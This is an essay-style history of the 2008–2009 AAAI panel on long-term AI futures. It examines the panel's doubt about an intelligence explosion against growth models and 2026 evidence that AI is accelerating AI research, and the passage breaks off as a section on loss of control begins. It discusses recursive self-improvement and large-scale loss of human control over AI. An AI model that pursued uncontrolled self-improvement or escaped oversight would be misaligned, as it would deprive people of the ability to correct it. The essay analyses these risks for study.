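# The 2008–2009 AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures

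## Origins, members and the meeting at Asilomar

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who considered in 2008 and 2009 how their field might affect society in the long run. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Most members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. That August, the chairs published an interim report a few pages long.

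The panel had doubts about two ideas that had found a large audience outside the field. One was that machines might set off a runaway growth of machine intelligence by designing their own successors, and the other was that people might lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel still thought research on both would be useful. Two of its three working groups dealt with more immediate matters, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal liability for the actions of autonomous systems.

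### The association and its president

AAAI, formerly called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979. Its goals include promoting AI research and the responsible use of AI. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes it as the oldest scientific society in the field. A study commissioned by its president therefore came from the mainstream of the profession, which is a large part of why such a short document received attention.

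Horvitz's explanation of why he wanted the panel has shifted a little over the years. In July 2009, speaking to the reporter John Markoff for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he talked mostly about outside pressure. He thought computer scientists had to respond to the talk of superintelligent machines and AI systems running amok, and that sooner or later they would have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He compared the new technological hopes with the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

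Fifteen years later, in *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) instead emphasized the theme he had given his presidency, "AI in the Open World". AI was beginning to reach real applications when he took office, and by the theme he meant both building systems that work reliably on real tasks and taking responsibility for their effects on society. He used the panel to explore that responsibility.

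The two accounts are compatible, and the panel's written brief reflects both. The earlier one dates from the time, though, and Selman's later recollection supports it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years afterwards, Selman recalled that the warnings of risk had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. So the panel began at least partly as a reply to those warnings.

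### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy

The oldest of the ideas came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn, until machines far surpassed human ability. According to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, this process starts only above a certain level of intelligence, where each improvement helps the machine find the next.

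Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, later explored a related idea in lectures and novels. He called it the Singularity, the moment when people create machines smarter than themselves and change becomes so rapid that, in his words, the "human era will be ended". Vinge's term is better kept separate from Good's, though many writers use the two interchangeably. An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, and it would be one way of reaching a singularity, a point in history beyond which events move too fast or become too strange for anyone to foresee. The interim report mentions the two ideas together, and the panel doubted both.

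Neither idea implies that the outcome would be good or bad. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, thought it would be very good because he expected ultrasmart machines to bring longer lives and great wealth. His book *The Singularity Is Near* had made him the best-known optimist on the subject. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also found the prospect plausible, but it alarmed him enough that he argued governments should restrict the technologies involved.

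By 2009 the optimistic version had acquired institutions. Singularity University opened its first courses that summer to prepare people to shape the coming advances, and a film of Kurzweil's book was on its way. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) cited the book and the film as signs of a sense of urgency among people outside the field. Some members believed that the panel was meeting amid that urgency, but they did not say they felt it themselves.

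### The terms of reference

Horvitz's brief to the panel is still on AAAI's website. (The copy on his own site, AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, is missing most of the text and now contains a stray sentence about coronavirus vaccines.) The panel was to consider what successes AI might have and when, and what each would mean for society, including the possibility of "disruptive" change if several came together. It was also to review what people expected of increasingly competent machines, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence in various ways.

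Under a second part of the brief, members were to review and respond to the concern that people might lose control of "computer-based intelligences". This part mentions Good and Vinge, as well as films about machines that escape their makers. The report was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". That wording allows that the anxieties may have some basis, but it also treats the concern from the start as a public state of mind for scientists to assess and answer. Much of the interim report has the same tone.

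Horvitz wanted the members to consider steps that researchers might take in advance to improve the long-term outcome. He distinguished guidelines for scientists' research from policies that "constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. For the latter, the brief refers to the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, fictional rules built into robots, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. The members were also to consider legal, ethical and economic questions, and changes in how people relate to computers.

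The panel could not have covered this agenda in a two-day meeting, and it did most of its work before gathering at Asilomar.

### The members

Horvitz and Selman described the members they gathered as leading AI researchers, well known for their contributions to theory and practice. The membership fits that description and covers most of the branches of AI that existed in 2009. AAAI published only the members' names. The table adds each member's main field and employer at about the time of the study.

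| Member | Field | Institution | In the Asilomar photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Boden | Cognitive science, philosophy of AI | University of Sussex | Yes |
| Craig Boutilier | Decisions under uncertainty | University of Toronto | Yes |
| Greg Cooper | Probabilistic reasoning in medicine | University of Pittsburgh | Yes |
| Tom Dean | Automated planning | Google | Yes |
| Tom Dietterich | Machine learning | Oregon State University | Yes |
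| Oren Etzioni | Extracting information from the web | University of Washington | No |
| Barbara Grosz | Language, dialogue and collaboration | Harvard University | No |
| Eric Horvitz (co-chair) | Reasoning and decisions under uncertainty | Microsoft Research | Yes |
| Toru Ishida | Systems of many interacting programs | Kyoto University | No |
| Sarit Kraus | Automated negotiation | Bar-Ilan University | No |
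| Alan Mackworth | Reasoning with constraints, robotics | University of British Columbia | No |
| David McAllester | Machine learning, automated reasoning | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Yes |
| Sheila McIlraith | Knowledge representation | University of Toronto | Yes |
| Tom Mitchell | Machine learning | Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| Andrew Ng | Machine learning, robotics | Stanford University | Yes |
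| David Parkes | Economics and computation | Harvard University | Yes |
| Edwina Rissland | AI and law, reasoning from cases | University of Massachusetts Amherst | Yes |
| Bart Selman (co-chair) | Search and automated reasoning | Cornell University | Yes |
| Diana Spears | Robot swarms, safe learning agents | University of Wyoming | Yes |
| Peter Stone | Learning agents, robot soccer | University of Texas at Austin | No |
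| Milind Tambe | Teams of software agents, security | University of Southern California | Yes |
| Sebastian Thrun | Robotics, driverless cars | Stanford University | Yes |
| Manuela Veloso | Robotics | Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| David Waltz | Computer vision, machine learning | Columbia University | Yes |
| Michael Wellman | Markets and games among software agents | University of Michigan | Yes |

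The last column is based on a group photograph on AAAI's page, whose caption identifies 19 people as attendees at Asilomar. Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone are not among them. These six most likely took part only remotely, though some may have been at Asilomar and missed the photograph.

Nearly everyone on the list was a computer scientist. Boden came from philosophy and psychology as much as from computing, and Rissland had spent her career on legal reasoning, but the list included no practising lawyer, no economist from outside computer science, and none of the people who had made the case for an intelligence explosion. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had just published a book on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they found it interesting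 that nobody from the small machine ethics community had been at the meeting, given that the panel's agenda included ethics and behavioural rules for machines.

The omission looks less odd given Horvitz's aim. According to panel members Grosz and Stone, he intended "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI". The people who build AI systems would discuss among themselves where those systems might lead. The interim report fits that aim, and the panel's chairs recommended that ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars join later work.

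### Three groups, and a change of name

The panel worked in three focus groups, each with its own chair. AAAI's page and the interim report give the groups slightly different names.

| Chair | Name on AAAI's page | Name in the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| David McAllester | Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | Pace, Concerns, Control |
| Milind Tambe | Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Shorter-Term Challenges |
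| David Waltz | Ethical and Legal Challenges | Ethical and Legal Issues |

Of these three differences, only the one in the middle row matters much. A group on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances sounds like one that forecasts which abilities machines will gain and when, while a group on "shorter-term challenges" finds problems that deserve attention soon. The organisers of an AI conference still used the older name in mid-July 2009, when they announced a session on the study, but the chairs had dropped it by August. Years later, Horvitz (2016) blended the two names in a slide presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, as "Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term".

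Nobody has explained in print why the word was dropped, though perhaps the chairs just wanted a plainer title. The subject of timing is also missing from the interim report. The brief had asked for the panel's view of when AI might succeed at what, but the report gives no date or probability for any future advance. The panel never published a forecast, early or late, of when human-level AI would arrive, so anyone who cites it for one is mistaken.

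### From the first emails to the interim report

Horvitz commissioned the study in 2008, during his presidency. Members discussed the issues by email and telephone for several months before meeting in person at Asilomar to compare conclusions. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, called Asilomar the "final gathering" of a study that had lasted a year. People mistakenly call the whole study "the Asilomar meeting" because the place is so strongly associated with science policy.

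The meeting almost certainly took place on the weekend of 21–22 February 2009, the dates given in AAAI's caption. The New York Times gave the date as Wednesday, 25 February, and the chairs wrote only that it was at the end of the month. AAAI's caption is the better source because AAAI organised the event and the caption is more specific.

The meeting was private, and outsiders heard little about it until summer. On 15 July 2009 Horvitz and Selman moderated an hour-long session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. According to the conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), six members were to present highlights of the deliberations: Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz. Markoff's newspaper article followed on 25 July and gave many readers their first news of the panel. He wrote that a report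 would come out later that year. The interim report is dated August 2009.

In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel had not yet issued its final report. A scholarly collection on the singularity reprinted their text with that sentence unchanged (Horvitz and Selman 2012, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). Grosz and Stone, writing about the panel's findings in 2018, directed readers to AAAI's page, as did Horvitz in 2024. The 2026 version of that page offers two documents from the panel, the chairs' report and the slides from the IJCAI briefing. There is no sign that a final report appeared, and after 17 years it is safe to treat the interim report as the only one.

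The slides are the only other document from 2009 in which the panel's leaders set out its results. Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, lists what is probably the same file among its research publications as *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features* (2009), with "Futures" misprinted as "Features". The entry is dated July 2009 and described as "Highlights" of the study. Horvitz's 2016 presentation also has a page of findings, including some that are not in the interim report, such as advice to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning. That line dates from 2016, when such a jump was well under way, so it is weaker evidence of what members thought in 2009 than a line written that year would be.

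The panel led to another study. Horvitz concluded that many of the questions were too large for a single sitting, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). An endowment pays for a new panel of experts about every five years, for as long as Stanford exists. Nine of the original panel's 25 members took part in the first round of AI100. Grosz chaired the standing committee, which included Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell, and Stone chaired the first study panel, which included Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe. These nine include five of the six people missing from the Asilomar photograph, which suggests that lack of interest did not keep those five away in February 2009. AI100 also partly corrected the narrowness of the earlier panel by including scholars of law, political science, policy and economics on its first study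 panel.

### The other Asilomar meeting

Horvitz and Selman said they chose Asilomar because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting" and because of its history.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genetic material out of one organism and join it to that of another. The resulting recombinant DNA was very promising, but nobody could be sure what a bacterium carrying foreign genes might do if it escaped the laboratory. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and researchers observed it. In February 1975 leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar and agreed on guidelines that matched the strictness of the precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. The work then resumed under such rules. Scientists have since seen the episode as a case in which a profession recognized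 a hazard in its own work, stopped, and made rules before any accident had happened.

The chairs borrowed from the biologists' 1975 Asilomar meeting the general idea that scientists have a responsibility to society for what they develop. They also hoped to write a report as crisp and digestible as the 1975 one, for both scientists and the public. "However, the symbolism stops there," they wrote. The biologists had met during a moratorium to address an urgent problem, a new ability to manipulate genes that had emerged within a few years. AI had no moratorium and, in the chairs' view, no emergency, since the field had advanced gradually and its own practitioners tended to find the pace disappointing.

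That difference was real in 2009, but according to Selman's later slides, within about five years many researchers had come to see progress as accelerating dramatically. He then drew a different contrast, which has held up better. The experiments of the 1970s posed an immediate danger to researchers and the people around them, and physical containment did much to reduce it. A biologist could do the risky work in a sealed laboratory or decide not to do a particular experiment. Much of AI can't be controlled in these ways. Selman thought that researchers might well agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the techniques used in them would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars need autonomy as much as weapons do. He saw more promise in building safeguards into the systems themselves.

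In 2009, Markoff reported that the panel was looking for ways to guide research away from catastrophe, and that some of the work might, for instance, take place in a high-security laboratory. The interim report includes no such proposal. It also contains no guidelines for researchers, although Horvitz had asked the panel to consider whether they would be worth drawing up. The 2009 meeting ended with a list of subjects for further research, rather than rules like those from the 1975 meeting. That was a reasonable outcome if there was no emergency, but the name Asilomar suggests a firmer one than the panel produced.

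Markoff also asked Berg, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1980, about the new meeting. Berg thought scientists should start a conversation with the public early, before alarm and opposition harden. His example of waiting too long was genetically modified food, where the two sides had become entrenched and now "people talk right past each other". McAllester's group also recommended outreach to people outside the field, but it had already decided on the message. It wanted researchers to explain that the radical outcomes, utopia or catastrophe brought about by AI, were unlikely, and to share why scientists felt comfortable.

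## The doubt about an intelligence explosion

AAAI's interim report gives the panel's view of an intelligence explosion in one sentence. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, wrote that there was "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The word "overall" allows for members who disagreed, but the chairs did not say how many did, or how unlikely the others thought an explosion was. The closest they came to an estimate was in their advice on outreach, where they mentioned the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes, and they did not call an explosion impossible.

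The chairs described an intelligence explosion as a possibility "where computers one day begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". Good's original wording, quoted in Ord's (2026) mathematical study *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is more demanding. It starts with an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and ends with human intelligence "left far behind". The chairs' wording requires neither, so it would also cover a computer much less intelligent than a person designing a slightly more intelligent one, even if the improvements stopped after two rounds.

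The panel probably did not mean to doubt anything so modest. Most likely the chairs were summarizing Good's idea for readers new to it, and left out the part that makes it an explosion. Still, the wording affects what counts as evidence against them. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so a hasty critic could claim that what the panel doubted has already happened, but a fair test would use Good's fuller idea.

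### Three claims under one doubt

The chairs expressed doubt about the intelligence explosion and the "coming singularity" in the same sentence, and they described the "technological singularity" as a utopian notion best captured in the writings of Kurzweil and others. Their doubt therefore covers three claims: Good's about how machine intelligence grows, Vinge's about whether people could understand what comes next, and Kurzweil's that the result would be wonderful.

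Any of these could be true without the others. An intelligence explosion that ended in catastrophe, for example, would refute Kurzweil but not Good. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the scientific and political events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Nothing in this scenario grows without limit, yet the tenfold speed-up leaves governments unable to keep pace, which is most of what Vinge feared. MacAskill and Moorhouse also distinguish an intelligence explosion from a technology explosion, in which AI speeds up the other sciences, and from an industrial explosion, in which physical production rises sharply. AI could become far more capable for some time before factories and hospitals looked very different.

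Kurzweil is also an awkward representative of the singularity in its mathematical sense, where some quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. As Ord points out, Kurzweil thought this unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. He preferred an equation in which growth keeps accelerating but always stays finite.

The evidence also bears differently on the three claims. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive "within thirty years", a line Hutter (2012) uses as an epigraph in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. By 2023, no machine had surpassed people in all areas. Anyone on the panel who doubted that the singularity was "coming" on Vinge's schedule was right, but the missed date is very little evidence about what would happen once machines could design other machines.

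### The argument and its premises

Good's argument is so short that it is easy to miss how much it assumes. Spelled out, it has four premises:

- Machines come to match the best people at designing AI.
- Those machines then design others that are better designers still, and not just better at chess or translation.
- The gains compound. Each improvement helps with the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding one.
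- Nothing outside the process holds it back, such as a shortage of computing power, slow experiments or a lack of data.

If any of these fails, the explosion does not happen, or it shrinks into an ordinary spell of fast progress.

In 2009 a sceptic could have challenged any step in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Machines were nowhere near matching AI researchers. Even if they did match them, they might not produce better designers. One reason, given in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is that a system can improve on general tasks without improving at the specific research activities that are holding up development.

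Good had the least reason to be confident about compounding. He wrote that once ultraintelligent machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes that sentence and argues that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort. There are also outside limits, because researchers have to train an AI system to test even a brilliant idea for improving it, and training takes chips, electricity and time.

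The interim report does not identify which premise the panel rejected, or give the reasons for comfort that the panel wanted researchers to share. This is the biggest gap in the panel's treatment of the subject, because some of the possible reasons have held up much better than others. A member who found the idea far-fetched because computers could not do research would have had to reconsider by 2026, while one who expected the gains to fade could still have held that view fairly plausibly.

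### Whether slow progress was a good reason

In their contrast with the biologists of 1975, the chairs described AI's progress as "relatively graceful" and, to its own scientists, "somewhat disappointing". This could be a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, and although the chairs did not present it as one, it is the closest they came to explaining the scientists' comfort.

It would have been a reasonable ground for expecting machines to take a long time to match researchers, since a field that has moved slowly for fifty years probably won't have its next great success soon. The rest of Good's argument concerned what would happen when machines took over the research. All the progress the panel could look back on was made by people, so it couldn't answer that question. Disappointment is also a poor measure of speed, since it depends on what people had hoped for, and early AI researchers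 had hoped for a great deal. The chairs themselves went on to report an acceleration in putting AI to practical use.

The slow pace did not last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which came from reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Their *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) estimates the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 that length was about an hour for software tasks. By November 2026 the best public models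 had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

"Relatively graceful" was therefore wrong as a forecast of the pace. But neither fast nor slow progress is enough to establish whether an intelligence explosion will occur, and a small calculation shows why.

### Three curves that start out alike

Let I stand for the intelligence of the best machines, set to 1 at the start, and suppose that machines now do all the work of improving it. How fast they improve it depends on how intelligent they already are:

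dI/dt = kI^a

The left side is the rate at which I grows. The constant k, here 0.1 a year, sets the initial growth rate at 10% a year. The exponent a determines how that percentage changes as machines improve. If a is 1, it stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. If a is below 1, the rate falls because each further proportional gain is harder to get. If a is above 1, the rate rises.

The solution is (1 + 0.05t)² for a = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for a = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for a = 1.5, where t is the number of years.

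| Year | I when a = 0.5 | I when a = 1 | I when a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | No finite value |

After two years the three cases differ by about 2%, much less than the error in any measure of machine intelligence. At year 10 the fastest is still not quite twice the slowest. At year 19 it is more than a hundred times the slowest, and at year 20 the formula for a = 1.5 divides by zero.

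Someone living through year 2 would see graceful progress on all three curves. The panel was in an even worse position, because in 2009 machines did almost none of the work of improving AI, and the process in this example had not begun. Ord reaches the same conclusion more generally. If the growth rule can take any form, not just a power of I, the returns over a finite stretch cannot show whether the process will eventually explode.

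Ord treats an infinite value, like the one at year 20, as a sign that the equation must stop describing the real process at some earlier date. Such an equation could still be useful if it fitted well until capabilities had risen a thousandfold.

He also found a flaw in the equation itself. It assumes that improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain going straight back into research, but a new AI system takes time to design and train. Ord calls this the generation time. If the generation time is fixed at one year in the a = 1.5 case, so that each year's machines build the next year's, I reaches about 34 in year 19 and 53 in year 20. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite in every year.

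Ord proves that this stepwise growth can reach infinity by a certain date only if the generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. For example, if the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, all of them together take four years. But if a generation can never take less than, say, a week, growth can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvement in each generation. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the times can shrink without limit, so he expects the most explosive plausible case to be very fast growth that stays finite at every date.

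### The definitions and classes that members asked for

Some panelists recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to set out "different classes of such accelerating intelligences". They expected technical work to clarify how likely each variety was and what risks came with it.

This request is in tension with the plan to reassure the public, because some members thought researchers had not yet clearly defined one of the outcomes that the group wanted to call unlikely. The two positions are compatible, since a person may find every version of a vague idea improbable, but the request for a definition makes the reassurance seem somewhat less well founded.

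A little of the work already existed. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, wrote equations for a runaway process in 1985, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1999 and 2003, though Ord notes that few people know this literature. The interim report mentions none of these equations.

In 2010, the year after the panel met, the philosopher David Chalmers went much further and came close to supplying the list of weak points that the interim report lacks. According to Hutter's summary, Chalmers sorted the obstacles to a singularity into three groups. The first group is built into the process. Intelligence may have a ceiling, improvement may never take off, returns may diminish, or designers may get stuck at a design that no small change improves. The second group comes from events and choices, such as a disaster, active prevention, or people not wanting to go ahead. The third group covers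 failures of correlation, where growth in one ability does not improve the abilities people care about.

Chalmers avoided defining intelligence by arguing that various mental capacities go along with it and that these could explode. Hutter, a computer scientist, thought this left too much open and distinguished greater intelligence from greater speed. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that AI programs running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so speed explodes. But if every mind in a simulated world speeds up by the same factor, nobody inside notices anything unusual, and people outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow. Since neither group has witnessed an explosion of intelligence, Hutter asks whether one has happened at all.

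Writing about intelligence explosions grew quickly once AI companies began to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is for policymakers, and its co-authors include Horvitz and another panel member, Sheila McIlraith. Cunningham and colleagues wrote as economists. The panel's members had wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and by 2026 there were several.

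| Source | What "intelligence explosion" means | Must growth become infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves | No |
| Hutter | Intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level | No |
| Chan and colleagues | AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time | Yes |

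A person can now share the panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion under one of these definitions but not under another. Ord's argument about generation times makes the infinite version look close to impossible, but it gives no reason to doubt that years of progress could arrive in months.

Cunningham and colleagues classify accelerations by a single number, the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. This is the exponent a from the example. If it is below 1, progress fizzles out unless something else, such as more staff or more chips, keeps it going. If it is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The number combines two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on later ones, which is usually a drag because the easy discoveries come first. The second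 is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. An explosion is possible only if the second effect outweighs the drag.

They also describe a growth spurt, a class the panel could hardly have anticipated. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress would be rapid for a while. But even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still take half as much computing power as before, and further progress would depend on improving the other process.

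Many of these models measure efficiency, meaning how much research a given stock of chips can do, rather than intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating the two as the same. If enough weak researchers could always match a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure in the development of language models. That is implausible, and large numbers of mediocre AI programs may likewise fail to match a strong researcher. Ord agrees that the popular equations describe an explosion of labour and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence, so this part of the panel's request is still unmet.

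### AI speeding up AI research in 2026

All of this was theory until recently. That changed quickly at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to company reports collected by Chan and colleagues. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

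So machines have partly met the first premise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Anthropic regards these gaps as what separates present systems from one that could design its own successor without help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether all this work makes AI improve faster. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure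 were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public support for this is a combined score from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives METR's estimate that the score is growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

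METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These judgements directly address the premises about compounding and outside limits, and they do not favour the panel. Outsiders cannot check them properly, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

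Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). At the start of November, in its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had done so, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

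That last clause makes the announcement partly a forecast, and the company making it has reasons both to impress investors and to warn them. METR had been less cautious than the announcement about what had already happened. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read its findings as showing that Anthropic had also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

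In 2009, AI researchers thought the idea of machines building better machines was so remote that they called it a matter for science fiction. By the end of 2026, a leading company had told prospective shareholders that it expected AI to double the speed of its progress. The panel's doubt about a full explosion may still be right, but the pace of the field no longer supports it.

### The sceptics' case at the end of 2026

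A sceptic can accept nearly all of METR's findings and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. In the growth example, doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 while a stays at 1 permanently doubles the growth rate, but growth is still an ordinary exponential. Little more than a year of data is hardly enough to distinguish such a step from the start of an explosion. Even the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who finds the situation grim, allows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump with no change of pace before or after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. They do make the single jump harder to defend, but the number of models is small.

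Cunningham and colleagues estimated that for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power, a one-unit rise in AI capabilities, on a common index, would have to increase the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself, and progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger of an explosion very seriously, agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold.

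The 9% figure is rough and predates METR's assessment by seven weeks. Cunningham and colleagues also found evidence that it has been rising, so it could cross the threshold in the near future. A sceptic who relies on it is in a much less secure position than the panel was in 2009.

Cotra's arithmetic gives another reason for doubt, although she draws an alarming conclusion from it. AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power supplied half of the old progress and still grows at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling the rate of improvement in methods takes much more than triple the labour, or about nine times as much if labour and experiments matter equally. Allowing for the easier ideas running out, Cotra guesses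 that AI is now multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Cotra sees a tenfold gain in labour as a sign of how much AI already contributes, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A sceptic will notice that the tenfold gain only doubled progress. Extra labour will add even less if experiments become the limiting factor. The reply is that AI labour, unlike human labour, can grow tenfold again quite quickly. Both arguments depend on how far extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, which cannot be determined from the public data.

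Evidence on the rest of the compounding premise leans somewhat against the sceptics. Chan and colleagues rely on the returns to research effort, which corresponds to a in the example. If it is above 1, progress accelerates once machines do all the research. Historical data from three branches of AI put it between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The data are limited, though, and many things could slow progress. Experiments may need more computing power as models grow. A large training run can take three months or more. The supply of text from the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but a computer cannot check answers in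 biology the same way.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts the most weight on the delays. He simulated an agent that searches for discoveries by testing hypotheses. Greater intelligence helped it pick better hypotheses but did not shorten the tests. When each test took one unit of time, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units. When each test took a hundred, the same agent needed 902. Luuk concedes that the constraint is much weaker where everything happens inside a computer, as most AI research does. His result is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden transformation of medicine or industry, of the sort Kurzweil promised, than against machines that keep designing better machines.

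## The doubt about losing control, and research on checking machine behaviour

The panel's remaining doubt was about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". AAAI's interim report does not define the phrase, and people use "loss of control" for at least three different problems.

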